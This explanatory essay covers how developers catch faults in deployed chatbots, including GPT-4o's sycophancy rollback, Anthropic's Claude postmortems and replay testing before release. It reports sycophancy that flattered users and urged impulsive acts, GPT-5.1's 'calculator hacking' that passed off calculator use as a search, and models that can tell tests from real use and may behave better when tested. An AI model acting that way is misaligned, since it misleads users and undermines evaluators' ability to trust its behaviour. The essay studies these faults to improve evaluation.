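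OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

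Giving user ratings more weight can make the reward favor flattery over frankness. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its release checks measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

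The live comparison was a poor check for this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on such ratings. This was a problem of validity, because approval had stopped being a good sign of a useful answer. It wasn't strictly overfitting, since new users would probably have liked the model too.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within days, wide use had revealed a problem that the small trial missed, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of the evidence came from written complaints.

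In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later discover that advice was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners or relatives messages that the model had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, but a rating given before they sent the message wouldn't have reflected that. In about 50 other cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other false ideas that the model had endorsed. Most still believed them, so waiting longer for their ratings wouldn't have helped.

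Experiments also show that people like agreeable models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

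In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how accurate it remained when a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. Accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% with instructions to agree and validate. But in studies with 398 people, participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the other two significantly differently, despite the 51-point gap in accuracy.

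These participants were discussing policy opinions or getting advice on emails, so they had little chance to see the model give in to a user who was wrong about a fact. They may also have disliked a colder tone rather than the accuracy. Either way, a developer that chose a version by these ratings would have rejected the most accurate one.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when live comparisons look good. The tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but the only warning of a fault nobody has identified yet may still be expert testers' vague sense that something is wrong.

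### Faults and tastes in the same complaints

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers, but users soon complained that it struggled with basic tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79).

Some of these complaints had a technical cause. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 used an automatic switch to send each question to either a quick model or one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a post reprinted by Willison (2025) that the switch broke for part of launch day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". A benchmark that runs the reasoning model directly can't detect this fault, but users noticed its effects within hours.

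In the same post, Altman answered a different complaint by promising that paying customers could keep using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's menu. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people whose work the change disrupted from people who felt a personal loss. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

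If a model gets an equation wrong, that is a fault even if few users report it. Some users want warmer answers, a preference that a developer can satisfy with a setting. Users whose work is disrupted by the switch to a new model may just need time, with no change to the model. For example, a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to GPT-4o needs time to adapt them to GPT-5, even if GPT-5 is better. Platformer recommends that developers give several months' notice before withdrawing a model.

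The volume of complaints doesn't show how many people share a preference. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026, and it then retired the model from ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. The percentage may understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, and most of the users counted may not have been able to choose it.

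OpenAI used this feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users choose styles such as "Friendly". With a choice of styles, the model doesn't have to treat everyone the way one group prefers. But some of the warmth people missed may have been flattery, and Naveed and Fain greatly changed a model's accuracy just by changing its instructions. A developer that offers several styles should therefore test factual accuracy in each of them.

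A preview might have exposed the simple errors earlier, but it would have been less likely to reveal how people would react to losing GPT-4o, because they usually try a preview while the old model is still available.

### Slow reports and tangled causes

Users can also notice a real decline long before the developer finds its cause. Anthropic has published two accounts of such cases, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Each describes three overlapping problems.

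| Problem | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Software chose words wrongly | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
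| An instruction made answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In August 2025, the server problem at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic could not tell the first reports from the usual variation in complaints. Suppose users complain about 2% of normal replies and 10% of faulty ones. With 0.8% of replies faulty, the complaint rate rises only from 2% to about 2.06%. A routine change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. In the example, the complaint rate would then be about 3.3%, which is much easier to notice.

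Anthropic's benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations users hadn't reported, so they couldn't simply look up what had gone wrong. The symptoms weren't enough to identify the causes, either. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, much as DeepSeek's users had, but at Anthropic the fault was in the software running the model.

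The 2026 case shows how a response to one complaint can produce another. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had said it sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users then said the agent felt less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. A developer relying on usage logs could have taken that as approval, but Anthropic restored the old default after hearing from more customers.

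The agent was also losing its earlier reasoning because of a bug. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic didn't catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or staff use. Two unrelated changes, one of which existed only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce.

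The instruction to write less set a 25-word limit on Claude's text between tool calls. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set run after the complaints showed a 3% drop. If that was a fall from 70% to 67%, a tester would need about 3,700 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 attempts each, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, about as large as the drop.

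By 14 April, complaints were common enough that *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on them. Anthropic gave a full explanation about nine days later. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for silently degrading the product for seven weeks while users assumed the problem was their own. "Silently" is partly unfair, because Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting inside the program. But the criticism identifies a real weakness of feedback, because users who blame themselves have no reason to report a fault.

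A preview that ended before these problems began would have missed them all. Anthropic promised to introduce risky changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. After the 2025 failures, it had also promised to test its live systems continuously.

### Failures that users don't report

A user who believes a false answer won't complain. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 conversations between the public and ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Other language models labelled the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the final judgements. The study found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

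In the most common pattern, the user simply left. The model also often answered a different question from the one the user meant. Potts and Sudhof use the term "confidence trap" for cases where the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

The 79% figure probably exaggerates how often people miss failures. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they didn't object in a later one. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Someone who leaves after one answer may have noticed that it was wrong, and might still have sent the developer a thumbs-down.

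Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures remained invisible. The drop is much more informative than the continued invisibility, because the people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers and couldn't have reacted to them.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see an error. A preview released to programmers should therefore produce better reports than one released to people asking for facts they can't check. For factual answers, a developer needs someone to check a sample of replies, including ones users liked, against reliable sources.

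### Making the public the testers

Even when users report faults, they have to suffer them first. People can fairly object to a company testing an unfinished product on them, especially when they use it for health or personal problems. A preview label warns the person who chooses the model, but others affected may never see it, such as the customers of a shop that builds a preview into its help desk.

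GPT-4o's users had even less warning, because OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and didn't announce it beforehand. OpenAI later said it planned, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase for volunteers to test models before release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so a trial with 50,000 volunteers would have exposed one in 10,000 users to the flattering version.

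Limited access reduces the harm, but the developer may still miss the fault. The small group that tried the GPT-4o update liked it, and volunteers may be more enthusiastic than the average user. An alpha phase works better if the developer also asks specific questions and has experts read some of the conversations.

Limiting access is harder when the developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on its own servers. Marketing AI Institute quotes Paul Roetzer objecting that with an open model "you can't roll these things back". Tencent can release a better Hy3, but it can't delete copies of the preview from other people's computers.

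A developer could run the preview only on its own servers and publish the weights after fixing it. This would limit the spread of the worst faults, but companies that host open models would have less time to find problems in their own software. Outsiders would also be unable to compare the preview with its successor unless the developer later released both.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

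Developers can avoid some of this harm by testing a new model on conversations that people have already had with an old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations and remove identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
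3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use other models to look for new kinds of bad behaviour and to count the known kinds.
5. After release, count them again in real conversations and compare the forecast with the result.

Because the graders judge the reply itself, they can find a fault even when the user approved of the reply. They could probably have found GPT-4o's flattery this way if they had looked for it.

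OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users about tools and producing banned content. The researchers made their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The typical forecast across the models was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7.

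But a developer could simply assume that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no more accurate overall. It was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine whose rates had changed less. This is an advantage because large changes matter most to a release decision, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

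GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues later concluded that a replay test would have found this behaviour before release. But one of their forecasts, of how often it would occur in GPT-5.4, was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

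Replay has other limits. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The new model writes only one reply, so the test can't show how a user would respond to that reply. And old conversations can't fully represent the tasks that people will try with a more capable model.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions can change files or send messages. Letting an untested model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave that model the original session, the program's code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

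Then they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no such help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, and that the tests caught failed tool calls and a setup that lacked the software needed to read tool calls. Nubank found these baseline failures without a preview. But it replaced any tool that could change something with an imitation, so the tests couldn't reveal slow responses or faults in the bank's own systems.

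### Turning complaints into tests

A developer can also save the exact request that caused a fault and run it on every later version. After the 2025 failures, Anthropic added automatic checks for unexpected characters to its release process. Such checks take little effort and can catch a repaired fault if it returns.

A collection of old failures is much less useful for estimating how common a fault will be. OpenAI keeps a set of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested whether this set could predict if each kind of banned content would become more or less common in a new model, counting only kinds whose real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The set predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while replaying ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time.

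A test built from old failures is unrepresentative in the same way as one built from replies users flagged. A new model can do better on it even if users run into as many failures as before.

### Private and renewed questions

Developers can slow contamination by keeping their tests private, but private questions don't necessarily resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish test sessions from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests, including two private groups, and labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during a test than it does with users.

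Regularly renewing a test helps keep it close to current use. OpenAI also tried its replay method on 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent conversations. The age of the public conversations may explain the gap, but they also came from a separate free service whose users may have wanted different things. They were still useful, and outsiders can use them without access to a company's private logs.

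Renewing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose Heron, the invented bug-fixing model, scores 80% on June's questions, and a new version scores 76% on July's. The new version may be worse, or July's questions may be harder. If the old version scores 72% on July's questions, the new one is probably better. The developer therefore has to keep the old version available and run it on each new set.

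### How developers can overfit these tests too

Replayed conversations carry the same risk of adaptive overfitting as any other reused test. A developer can reduce this risk by switching to a fresh batch, or by saving one batch for the final decision.

Developers may also contaminate the test by training on the same users' conversations that they use for testing. To guard against this, they can test on messages sent after training ended and keep some users' conversations out of training entirely.

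Testing on new conversations doesn't help if the developer has overfitted to the grader, because the grader will miss the same kinds of errors in them. Suppose 100 in 100,000 replies contain a false claim about a tool, and the grader detects 50 of them. The developer then trains the model until the grader detects only ten, but the 50 it can't detect remain. The reported rate has fallen by 80%, while the real rate has fallen by 40%, from 100 to 60.

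Williams and colleagues fix their graders before release and use the same ones afterwards, which prevents a developer from redefining a fault to make its forecast look good. Publishing the forecasts in advance would also let outsiders see which ones were wrong. But in the example, an unchanged grader would count ten both before and after release, so the forecast would seem perfect even though the grader missed most of the false claims. To find them, people would have to check a random sample of replies, including those the grader had passed.
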